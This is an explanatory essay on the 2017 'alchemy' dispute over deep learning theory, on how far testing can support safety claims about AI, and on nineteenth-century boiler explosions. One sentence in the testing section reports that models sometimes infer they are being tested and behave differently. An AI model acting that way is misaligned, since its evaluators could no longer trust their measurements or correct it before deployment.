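# Deep learning as alchemy, and whether practice can safely run ahead of theory

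## What it means for practice to run ahead of theory

Deep learning is the technique behind most current artificial intelligence, including the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. A computer adjusts a large mathematical function, called a neural network, using examples until its outputs are good. The technique works very well, but nobody fully understands why. Researchers found most of its recipes by trial and error, which is why the machine-learning researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared their field to alchemy in December 2017. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that engineering has almost always come before theory. Even *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), which is optimistic about theory, describes the training and use of large models as still "more alchemy than science".

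### Training a network

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a simple nonlinear step (such as setting negative values to zero) and passes the output on. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, which are random before training.

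Training also requires a dataset of examples and a loss, which is a single number for how bad the network's outputs are on those examples. The computer then lowers the loss by gradient descent. It works out, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. In a network with one weight, w, and a loss of (w − 3)², the gradient at w = 0 is −6. With η = 0.1, the weight moves from 0 to 0.6, then to 1.08, and continues towards 3, where the loss is zero. With η = 1.1, it moves from 0 to 6.6, then to −1.32, and each step ends further from 3 than the last.

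Mathematicians understand gradient descent well on convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, but the loss of a real network is not convex. *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks* (2022) points out that even certifying that a point is a local minimum of a non-convex function can be computationally intractable. Engineers train networks with gradient descent anyway, and it often reaches the lowest possible training loss. Researchers can record every weight, gradient and intermediate value, so Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of explaining training to the complexity of the process, which has billions of interacting parts.

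### Representations

While a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, and that list is the network's representation of the input at that layer. A list of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper. Real representations are much longer lists, hence points in a space of many more dimensions, but the geometry works the same way. Suppose three networks each turn the same three pictures into points:

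| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Cat–dog distance | Cat–truck distance | Dog–truck distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 5) | 1 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Network B | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (−5, 1) | 1 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Network C | (1, 0) | (1, 5) | (2, 0) | 5 | 1 | 5.1 |

B's arrangement is A's rotated by a quarter turn, so the distances between pictures are the same in both, even though the two share no coordinates. C gives the cat exactly the same coordinates as A does but places it next to the truck, perhaps because both pictures have a red background. Judged by distances, A and B represent the pictures in the same way, and C represents them differently.

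When researchers compare distances, they don't have to work out which number in one system corresponds to which number in the other. Neuroscientists use the same method to compare brain regions with computer models, or one species with another, as *Representational geometry* explains. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used it to compare vision models with language models. They gave pictures to the vision models and the captions of those pictures to the language models, then compared the two patterns of similarity. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its pattern tended to resemble that of the vision models. They hypothesize that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Researchers disagree about how to score the likeness, since different formulas measure different aspects of the geometry.

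All of this concerns the inside of a network. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, distinguishes representational similarity from functional similarity, which compares outputs. Networks A and B could represent every picture identically even if one labels them correctly and the other has a last layer trained to mislabel them. Harm comes from outputs and actions, so an argument from similar representations to safe behavior must also show how those representations affect what the networks output or do.

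### Three things called theory

People who ask for a theory of deep learning may want a mathematical guarantee, a proof that a method reaches a stated result under stated conditions. Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent can reach the lowest possible training loss in networks of practical size, provided that the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of training examples. They also found that networks covered by this guarantee do well on new examples when the data are natural but badly when the data are random. Since the guarantee holds in both cases, it cannot by itself explain the success on natural data. According to *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning* (2017), older bounds on the error for new examples are not useful for many deep networks, because the complexity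 of the functions such a network can express far exceeds the number of training examples.

A tested explanation, by contrast, accounts for why a method behaves as it does and yields predictions that experiments could have contradicted. The best case so far concerns the learning rate, η. In the one-weight example, training blows up once the curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η. Experimenters who trained real networks on the full dataset at every step found that the sharpness (the curvature in the most curved direction) climbs to about 2/η and then hovers there. The explanation is that the weights start to oscillate across the steep direction, and the oscillation pushes them towards flatter regions. Simon and colleagues report that equations built on this idea closely predict the path of the weights. The equations are not guaranteed to hold for every network, and they don't describe what a network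 learns. No one can explain quantitatively why the sharpness climbs in realistic networks.

That last matter belongs to a theory of abstractions. An abstraction is a summary that keeps what is useful and drops the detail, as temperature does for the motion of molecules. Such a theory would establish which abstractions any capable learner must form, whatever its design. One conjecture of this type is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world has summaries that many kinds of mind will come to use. Mathematicians have proved limited results in this direction. Under certain assumptions about how the world generates data, networks that reach the best possible value of their training objective must have converging representations. These proofs do not show whether gradient descent reaches that optimum or why any particular training trick helps.

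A field can also prosper with none of the three. Neural networks worked even though, as LeCun recalled in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, they had "no guarantees of convergence". Developers of large models rely on scaling laws, which are regularities found by measurement. Within a family of networks, the loss falls along a smooth power-law curve as computing power, data and network size grow. The curves are good enough to plan with, but nobody knows why they have this shape or what sets their steepness. This is practice running ahead of theory in its most comfortable form, because developers can still make predictions.

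### Evidence of usefulness and evidence of safety

A safety claim is a statement, with supporting evidence, that a given AI system will not cause a given harm under stated conditions. For example, a developer might claim that a chatbot, with its filters on, will not give members of the public workable instructions for making a nerve agent. Engineers have long used this idea. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the "safety case" in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites the standard definition of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

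It is easier to support a claim that a model is useful than a claim that it is safe. If a coding model repairs most of the faults in a representative test set, it is useful, and its failed repairs only lower the score. But if a model provides even one workable recipe for a nerve agent, the safety claim is false. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, writes that capability research demonstrates that a behavior is present and reports average performance, while safety research has to show that a behavior is absent and bound the worst case.

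The rarer a harm is, the more testing it takes to rule it out. If a system does harm in one use out of 100, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is 0.99^n, which drops below 5 percent at n = 299. Kaur (2026) gives the same number in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. For rarer harms, the number is roughly three divided by the rate, so a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses requires about 300,000 clean trials. The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they kill no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, whose RAND Corporation analysis *Driving to Safety* is the source of that figure, concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence.

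Tests still have value, as Kaur argues. If a model's rate of misbehavior is equally likely to be 1 in 100 prompts or 1 in 200, then by Kaur's formula a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, cuts the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to about 7 percent. With rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same clean run cuts it only to about 44 percent. Tests of ordinary size therefore give good evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. This matters because a model that looks safe in a small trial may go on to answer billions of requests, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

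More trials help only if they resemble real use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows how to bound the chance that a system's next output will contain a kind of failure not seen in testing, much as a naturalist might estimate the chance that the next animal seen will belong to an unrecorded species. The method doesn't require a theory of how the system works, but the test inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs in deployment, or from one that differs in a known way.

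That condition is hard to meet even with excellent data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often the newer model would misbehave after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, a respectable result for measurement alone. For one misbehavior, though, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later counted 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Unlike bridges and engines, models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently.

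Extending a safety claim from tested conditions to untested ones requires a basis, which may be an assumption that the two are alike, a measured trend that is expected to continue, or knowledge of how the system works. Feakins and colleagues stress that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that the absence of crashes in test flights is only part of the argument. Not every theory would provide this support. The one that Simon and colleagues see emerging favors accurate predictions of average behavior over strict worst-case bounds, but a safety claim about a rare catastrophe depends on the worst case.

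Whether practice can safely run ahead of theory also depends on how bad the failures would be. When failures are small and reversible, developers can release a system, see how it fails and fix it, so building first and explaining later is a reasonable way to make it safe as well as useful. Most everyday faults of chatbots are probably like this. But the philosopher Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that there is "no opportunity to learn from errors" with disasters that would end or permanently cripple human civilization. The case for having a theory first is therefore strongest for the gravest harms, which are also the hardest to rule out by testing.

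### The question

Representational convergence might let us do without the missing theory. If separately trained networks increasingly represent the world as one another do, and as people do, an AI system's concept of a person or an injury might match the human one even in situations nobody has tested. Is measured similarity enough to support a safety claim, or does the claim need a theory of which abstractions minds must share?

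The evidence starts with the arguments of the 2017 exchange and the history of technologies that preceded their theories. It continues with controlled experiments on deep learning methods, measurements of similarity between models, experiments that intervene on representations, and theorems about abstraction. It ends with the record of safety claims for current systems and the arguments for and against basing such claims on convergence.

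## The 2017 alchemy talk and the replies to it

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted the Test of Time award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine-learning conference, for a paper from ten years earlier. He had written the paper with Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, and they had prepared the acceptance speech together. The speech began with the story of the paper, which illustrates what they meant by rigor.

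### A bound that asked for too much

The paper, *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, was about one of the most popular methods of its time. A kernel machine classifies a new input by comparing it with the training examples, using a function k(x, y), the kernel, that scores how alike two inputs are. Standard training scores every example against every other, so a million examples require a trillion scores. Rahimi and Recht found a shortcut. For many common kernels, the score equals an average over random waves:

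k(x, y) = average of 2 cos(w·x + b) cos(w·y + b), over random w and b

Here w sets the direction and frequency of a wave, and b sets its starting point. Rahimi and Recht sampled D random waves and described each input by the height of each wave at that input. They then trained a simple linear model on those D numbers, which avoided having to score pairs of inputs.

The error from averaging D random waves shrinks in proportion to 1/√D, so an error of 1 percent takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 waves. The paper's guarantee, which had to cover all pairs of inputs at once, required tens of thousands, but a few hundred were enough in the experiments.

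Rahimi and Recht needed two more papers to explain the gap. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (Rahimi and Recht, 2008) bounds the classifier's error on new examples directly, in terms of the number of examples and the number of random features, regardless of how closely the features approximate any kernel. The 2007 bound was correct, but it applied to the error in approximating the kernel, and a classifier can be accurate even when the features approximate the kernel poorly.

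So the prizewinning method had itself run ahead of its theory for about a year. Its inventors published it before they could explain how well it worked, but they treated this gap as a problem to solve. In the talk, Rahimi associated this habit with the "rigor police", a joking name for a few researchers at the conference who challenged weak arguments.

### The charge

Rahimi said that, ten years on, machine learning had become alchemy. He meant this partly as praise. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he credited alchemists with discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine. But alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists had to abandon most alchemical theories before modern physics and chemistry could develop.

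On this account, the alchemists' recipes outlasted their explanations. Deep learning methods could likewise work for reasons other than the ones their users give. A wrong explanation does little harm while everyone sticks to the recipe, but it becomes dangerous when someone uses it to predict what the method will do in a new setting.

Rahimi thought alchemy was fine for a photo-sharing service. But engineers were now building systems that "govern healthcare and mediate our civic dialogue", and he wanted those to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge". He said little else about safety. He did not describe a system that had hurt anyone, and the three complaints that followed came from the daily work of researchers.

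### The complaints and the corrections

Rahimi showed that gradient descent can stall even on a toy problem. He used a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another. This is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, and Rahimi had generated the correct answers with a single matrix, so a perfect solution existed. Gradient descent reduced the loss quickly at first, then became very slow well short of that solution. An older algorithm, Levenberg–Marquardt, found the perfect solution.

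The matrix was extreme. Its condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches any input, was 10^20, and computers normally carry only about 16 significant digits. After a colleague questioned the figure, Rahimi and Recht reported in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, posted on December 11, 2017, that a condition number of 10^5 gave similar behavior, and they published the code so that others could try it. The complaint still holds at the lower figure, but the mathematics of gradient descent predicts slow progress on badly conditioned problems, so this example was less mysterious than the talk suggested.

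In the addendum, Rahimi and Recht argued that engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent or a close variant can train it. As a result, an optimizer that reaches a lower training loss faster can do worse on new examples. They thought gradient descent had no special advantage for learning, and that it might appear to have one only because engineers had selected the networks that suit it.

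Rahimi also complained that training is fragile. He told the audience about a colleague, Boris, whose network had stopped working after someone on another team changed how the software rounded numbers. This turned out to be his weakest example. The network used Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that scales its steps with a running average of squared gradients:

new average = β₂ × old average + (1 − β₂) × latest squared gradient

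Engineers usually set β₂ to 0.999. Cut to two decimal places, 0.999 becomes 0.99, but rounded to two decimal places it becomes 1.00, and the change in the software had an effect of this kind. With β₂ = 1, the latest gradient counts for nothing, the average never leaves its starting value of zero, and the computer ends up dividing by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was a bug in the software and no fault of the algorithm. They stood by two other cases, which users of Google's TensorFlow software had reported. In those, adding the same numbers in a different order sent gradient descent to a dramatically different solution. (Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the last digits.)

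Rahimi's most telling complaint was about batch normalization, which takes the values that a unit in the network produces for a small batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so that 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Networks usually train much faster with it. Its inventors attributed this to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of later layers' inputs as the early layers change during training. Rahimi objected that nobody had shown that the technique reduces this shift, or why reducing it should speed up training. The analogy with alchemy fits well here, because the field had a recipe that worked and an explanation that few people had checked. Later experiments counted against that explanation. Rahimi had meant to add that batch normalization "works amazingly well in practice", but according to the addendum,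 he left the sentence out in a moment of stage panic.

He closed by asking researchers to run more experiments to explain puzzling phenomena and fewer to win benchmarks, which are standard tests with a score. He also asked them to build tools that can run methods other than gradient descent, such as solvers for systems of linear equations, on problems with billions of variables. Both would help researchers, but a hospital still couldn't tell from them whether to trust a particular system.

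### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, replied in a post the next day that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong.

LeCun argued mainly from history. He said that lenses and telescopes came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before the aerodynamics of flight, radio and data communication before information theory, and the computer before computer science. If he is right about these cases, inventors do not need to wait for theorists. The list does not show whether the inventions were safe before the theory existed, and early steam engines were not. Even *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021), Quanta Magazine's sympathetic retelling of the argument, cautions that alchemy "overpromised and underdelivered" and that people today may put too much confidence in algorithms.

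LeCun also explained the pattern by saying that theorists like simple phenomena and will not take up a complicated one until it has practical importance. This is an argument for the empirics-first view, which holds that working methods should come first and explanations later. If he is right, holding back a method until someone explains it could also delay the explanation.

LeCun wrote with the most feeling about his own career. He blamed "exactly this kind of attitude" for the field abandoning neural networks for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked. Researchers had preferred convex methods, whose convergence they could prove, and kernel machines, which LeCun called "glorified template matching". He compared these researchers to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light while knowing that the keys are somewhere else. He also mentioned "1957-style random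 feature methods", an apparent criticism of the paper that had just won the prize. The delay he describes was real, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from a preference for proofs, since the large datasets and fast chips that neural networks later relied on were not yet available.

Finally, LeCun told Rahimi to "fix it" by working on the theory instead of complaining that others had not. He wrote that criticizing practitioners for the lack of theory was like criticizing James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who helped found thermodynamics. LeCun had some standing to say this, because he had long tried to interest mathematicians in deep learning and was helping to organize a February 2018 workshop for that purpose.

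Much of this was aimed at a position Rahimi had not taken, since he had not proposed giving up methods that lack a theory. Within days, the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár wrote in *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) that he thought LeCun had ended up arguing against points that were not in the talk. But Rahimi had spoken fondly of the rigor police, and LeCun, who had spent a decade at odds with such people, may understandably have heard a threat.

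### What Rahimi and Recht wanted

Rahimi replied about six hours later, in a softer tone, with *Response to Yann LeCun*. He saw the problem as one of pedagogy and wrote, "I don't think the problem is one of theory." Experts like LeCun had run so many experiments that they had an intuition for what would work, he argued, but newcomers saw only magic because researchers talked about entire models and not their small parts. He wanted "simple experiments" and "simple theorems" that would let people share those insights. He agreed that alchemical methods were important because they speed up work and fix immediate problems. A colleague had already told him a year earlier to fix the situation himself, but he had found the task too large for a small group, so his talk was a plea for help.

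LeCun accepted the point about teaching but doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks exist. According to Synced, he compared the situation to the three-body problem, the question of how three masses move under each other's gravity, for which there is no general formula. The comparison is partly fair. Astronomers can still calculate where three bodies will be next year, because they know the law of gravity and can compute the motion step by step, and a developer can likewise run a network on any chosen input and see the output. But the developer cannot tell which untried inputs will produce a bad output.

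The addendum went further than Rahimi's reply in playing down mathematics. It described the most important part of rigor as "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". It argued that empirical work had too often come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they worked, and it treated "because it worked" as a justification of last resort. It called for controlled experiments like those physicists run, which change one thing at a time to explain a complex system. It denied that the aim was to slow down innovation, and it defined alchemy neutrally, as a methodology that produces practical results.

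Rahimi soon made concrete suggestions. MindBlog (2018) quotes a report in *Science* in which he recommended ablation studies, where researchers remove one part of an algorithm at a time to see what each part contributes. He also recommended "sliced analysis", which breaks a score down to check whether a gain in one area hides a loss in another. Of everything he asked for, this probably bears most directly on safety. For example, a new medical model might raise average accuracy from 90 to 92 percent but do worse on patients with a rare disease. Only sliced analysis would show the decline.

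By this stage the two sides were not far apart. Both valued tricks that work and wanted more understanding, and neither wanted to ban anything. Yiran Chen of Duke University, who tried to reconcile them, thought that LeCun had overreacted and that the positions hardly conflicted. But the two sides got this close partly by dropping the sentence about health care. Difficulty onboarding newcomers is not a reason to keep a system out of a hospital. In the addendum, Rahimi and Recht mentioned safety only at the end, alongside ethics, fairness and interpretability, as equally important work that complemented their own. LeCun never answered the point about safety, and Rahimi did not press him on it.

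### Other replies

Huszár came closest to a position both sides could build on. He accepted methods that lack a theory but wanted them evaluated rigorously. Getting a new idea to work in deep learning takes many attempts, and researchers then report the best one. If 20 useless variants each have a 5 percent chance of looking like an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Huszár also complained that his colleagues resisted theory even when they had it. He had found a flaw in the reasoning behind scheduled sampling, a way of training text generators partly on their own output, and people had replied that the method must be correct because it had won a competition. Huszár thought that a method that works for reasons other than the stated ones is still a problem. This seems right for a safety claim, because people use the stated reason to decide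 where else to trust the method.

In 2018 Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, responded to LeCun's car keys analogy in a Windows on Theory post, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*. He agreed with LeCun that a rigid demand for theory can get in the way of useful algorithms. But he argued that someone who wants to understand the terrain, and not just recover the keys, does well to start where the light is good and work outwards. This is a reasonable defense of studying toy networks such as Rahimi's, provided that the understanding eventually extends to the networks used in practice.

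Barak also mentioned that, when teaching cryptography, he often compares the field before its modern theory to alchemy. He did not develop the comparison, but it may suit questions of safety better than LeCun's telescopes do. A telescope is good if it usually works, but a cipher has to withstand people looking for a single way to break it, as does a chatbot that must never give out a weapon recipe.

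The argument had cooled by February 2019, when the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton held a one-day meeting subtitled "Alchemy or Science?". In *The Epistemology of Deep Learning*, the organizers asked how the field could "combine rapid innovation with solid science and engineering". Several abstracts in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* (2019) made points similar to Rahimi's. Zachary Lipton criticized experiments "divorced from falsifiability", and Joelle Pineau described how hard it was to reproduce results in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and reward. Shai Shalev-Shwartz proposed studying simplified stand-ins for real networks and data.

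LeCun spoke there too and repeated his list of inventions. But he now called empiricism "a perfectly legitimate method of investigation, albeit an inefficient one", and said that the field's challenge was to develop an equivalent of thermodynamics for learning and intelligence. He thought a theory, even a purely conceptual one, would greatly accelerate progress, although he expected general theories to have limited practical use. This view of theory is more generous than the one in his post, but it still concerns the pace of progress.

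The word has stayed in use. In 2024 Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon gave a talk subtitled "A lukewarm defense of alchemy" at a workshop on scientific methods for understanding neural networks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, seemed quite happy with the label in May 2023, when VentureBeat quoted him comparing training to "maybe alchemy or transmutation" and calling the result so mysterious that "you can study it for years". LeCun still objected to it that year, complaining that people who ascribe magical properties to theory dismiss real engineering as alchemy.

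### Where LeCun and Recht stand now

LeCun has since followed his own advice to fix it. His preferred design for AI systems is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in which a network learns to predict its representation of one view of the data, such as part of a picture, from its representation of another. The network can make perfect predictions by giving every input the same representation, but those predictions are useless. Engineers had prevented this collapse with various tricks. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare the result to a game of Whac-A-Mole and write that a lack of theory "has led to ad-hoc R&D". They also complain that theorists had mostly justified existing solutions after the fact.

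Balestriero and LeCun instead ask how a network's representations should be spread out when nobody knows yet what tasks they will serve. They prove that, under their assumptions, the best arrangement is an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in every direction. An example with two directions shows part of the reason. When someone fits a linear predictor to the representations, the uncertainty in its coefficients is proportional to 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the variances in the two directions. If both are 1, the sum is 2. If they are 1.9 and 0.1, the total variance is unchanged but the sum rises to about 10.5, because the representations vary so little in the narrow direction that its coefficient is hard to estimate.

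Balestriero and LeCun then added a single term to the training objective that pushes the representations towards this shape, and dropped the tricks. They report stable training across more than 60 network designs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, a linear classifier on top of one of their large networks reached 79 percent accuracy. The proof came before the design and made it simpler, an exception to LeCun's own rule. However, the theorem concerns prediction error on future tasks, and would hold equally for a network put to a harmful use.

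In 2017 Recht and Rahimi lamented that empirical work had become a matter of beating benchmarks, but Recht's views have since shifted. Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, credits the field's progress to shared data, code that anyone can rerun and competitive testing. He argues that classical statistics, with its significance tests and error bars, has repeatedly given machine learning bad advice, and that researchers would have built nothing if they had followed it. Recht (2026), in *Benchmarking Culture*, wrote that machine learning "has no foundation beyond evaluation", adding that he meant this as a description, not a recommendation. A slide in *2026 ICML Tutorial* (2026) also quotes him as skeptical that optimization theory "helps us do anything".

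This reversal is smaller than it looks. Recht never thought that more theorems would solve the problem, and the one rule he would now impose, stronger norms of openness about code, data and models, would make controlled experiments easier. But the two have partly changed places, since Recht clearly values competitive benchmarks more than he did and LeCun has become more impatient with trial and error.

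### Speed and trust

LeCun argues well about how a field should look for methods that work. His historical examples and his account of the lost decade both suggest that demanding explanations in advance slows invention, and the progress of deep learning since 2017 has strengthened his case. But Rahimi's remark about health care raised the question of what people should know about a system before they depend on it, and a method worth developing may still be the wrong one to rely on in a hospital.

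Others have since made similar distinctions. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, observes that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use, and that people who argue about benchmarks often have different uses in mind. Recht, a firm defender of building first, makes the same distinction almost in passing in his later writing. He quotes with strong agreement the statistician Andrew Gelman's summary of his position, which is that outsiders should not restrict researchers in the hope of speeding up research but can tell them what to do "for safety or public policy reasons".

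Trust does not always require a theory. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms they only partly understand, because clinical trials have shown what the drugs do. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this kind of discipline operational rigor, meaning the testing, monitoring and sound design that make a system reliable in practice. He writes that in AI, operational rigor "substitutes for" understanding rather than deriving from it. This is perhaps the best reply LeCun could have made to Rahimi. But here too, tests must resemble real use, and Nguyen notes that researchers have no robust general way to tell when an input falls outside the range on which a network was trained. He also judges that methods for controlling models' behavior have not kept pace with the models' capabilities.

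LeCun addressed safety later, in a 2023 TIME interview titled *Yann LeCun*, where he compared AI to jet airliners, which became very safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". He said nobody would put a thousand passengers on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, and he expects the builders of advanced AI to show the same good sense. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes slides in which he compares worrying about superhuman AI now to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, and accepts that slight mistakes may hurt some people, as they did with cars and airplanes.

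This is a serious answer as long as the failures are survivable, but TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. The example also fits awkwardly with LeCun's account of the history of inventions. He told TIME that explaining how engineers made turbojets safe would require going into complicated mechanical engineering and thermodynamics, so engineers already had the theory by the time of the jet engine and used it. In VentureBeat, the machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert made a related objection to LeCun's comparisons. He said engineers can build a dam of any size because theory captures the basic dynamics, whereas large language models are "bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate". Gilbert's claim that older engineering generally rested on established science is historically doubtful, but his point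 about scale does not depend on it.

LeCun's proposal for safe AI goes beyond refinement by trial and error. He told TIME that designers could hard-wire objectives into a system so that it "by construction, cannot produce an output" that violates its guardrails. That would be a guarantee of the sort he mocked researchers in 2017 for preferring, and its value would depend on how the system interprets the guardrails. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a later conversation, he describes the systems he is now trying to build, which predict in an abstract representation that leaves out whatever they cannot predict. He considers the search for such representations the root of science and, he would argue, of intelligence. In such a system, a guardrail against injuring people can work only if the learned representation keeps the details that distinguish an injury from a harmless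 event, in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones.

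## What happened with earlier technologies that came before their theories

LeCun cited the steam engine as proof that engineers do not have to wait for a theory, and he is right about the history of invention. Engineers pumped water out of mines with steam for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics, which, according to Quanta Magazine, grew out of a long and confusing period of tinkering with steam engines. But steam boilers killed thousands of people, so their history is also a test of whether practice can safely run ahead of theory.

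### Watt's warning

*High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a 1994 paper by Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021), recounts how high-pressure steam engines spread despite James Watt's opposition. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton built engines that ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made the engines more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt thought the danger of explosion unacceptable. Their patent expired in 1800, and Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon brought out high-pressure engines. Watt's campaign against them slowed their adoption in England, where Trevithick complained that his rivals were exaggerating the accidents. Americans put the engines on steamboats, and by the early 1850s boats on the western rivers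 usually ran at 175 to 200 pounds per square inch, according to Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008).

A boiler under pressure holds water well above its normal boiling point. If the iron splits, the pressure drops and some of that water turns to steam almost at once. Bernhardt writes that a cubic foot of boiling water at 60 to 70 pounds per square inch carried as much energy as a pound of gunpowder, and a steamboat boiler held hundreds of gallons.

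Engineers fitted boilers with a safety valve, which is a weighted lid that the steam lifts when the pressure gets too high, and a fusible plug, which is a piece of soft metal that melts when the boiler gets too hot. The number of explosions continued to rise. Leveson's main explanation is that engineers had quickly learned a great deal about what steam does in the cylinder but knew little about how pressure builds up in a boiler, what corrosion does to it or why it explodes.

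Leveson also blames the designers' assumption that owners and operators would behave carefully. Safety devices reduced output, so people disabled them, and a better theory of steam would not have stopped that. Bartrip reports in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that British operators commonly put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and that a factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers with at least four storeys of workers above them.

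The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. A steamboat captain gave almost identical figures, which Bernhardt considers slightly exaggerated, citing a 1993 recount that found 2,221 deaths in roughly the same period.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

Engineers found it hard to learn from these explosions. According to a biography of the engineer William Fairbairn on Electric Scotland, the blast usually destroyed the evidence and killed the people who could best have explained it, and owners were reluctant to incriminate themselves. With little evidence to go on, some people thought that water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Others blamed electricity, and one reputable engineer held that water added to an overheated boiler turned instantly into explosive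 steam.

The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, began studying boiler explosions in 1830 and continued for about six years. The Treasury paid for the apparatus, and historians regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes the equipment, which included a small glass boiler with thermometers and a water gauge, a larger iron one, and others that the researchers blew up in an abandoned quarry. They showed that water does not decompose in a boiler. They also found that injecting water into hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, and that adding more water lowered it further. Steamboat men believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler, but the researchers burst one by raising the pressure gradually.

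The experiments also found a fault in the fusible plugs that nobody would have learned about by counting explosions. Steam pressure could force some of the metals out of the alloy, and what remained no longer worked as intended.

The researchers had no finished theory of heat, since physicists settled the laws of thermodynamics only around 1850. They ran controlled experiments, much like those that Rahimi and Recht later wanted for deep learning. But their results spread slowly. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that the separate report had a print run of only 500 copies, and that the government did not circulate long extracts widely until 1849. *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (Marten) describes a jury in Leicester that still accepted the theory of exploding gases in 1866.

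An attempt to turn the research into a device also went badly. Alexander Dallas Bache, who led the experiments, proposed enclosing the alloy in a tube to protect it from the steam. The inventor Cadwallader Evans used this idea in a "safety guard" that warned the crew of an overheated boiler, and by 1855 the Treasury had installed it on hundreds of steamboats. The engineers on board called it a nuisance and a humbug. Bernhardt thinks it did not work well, and strongly suspects that crews hardly ever left one free to act. Inspectors eventually let them use simple tin plugs instead. The cruder device replaced the one with the best scientific basis partly because the guard's designers had studied the boiler more carefully than they had studied the people who ran it.

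### What made boilers safer

Raw counts make steamboats look as if they were becoming more dangerous until Congress stepped in. But traffic on the western rivers grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852. The figures that Langlois and colleagues use imply 4 explosions in 1825 and 16 in 1852, so the risk per mile had fallen by about nine-tenths. Averages of their yearly rates show the trend:

| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles |
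| --- | --- |
| 1825–1832 | 4.3 |
| 1833–1844 | 1.6 |
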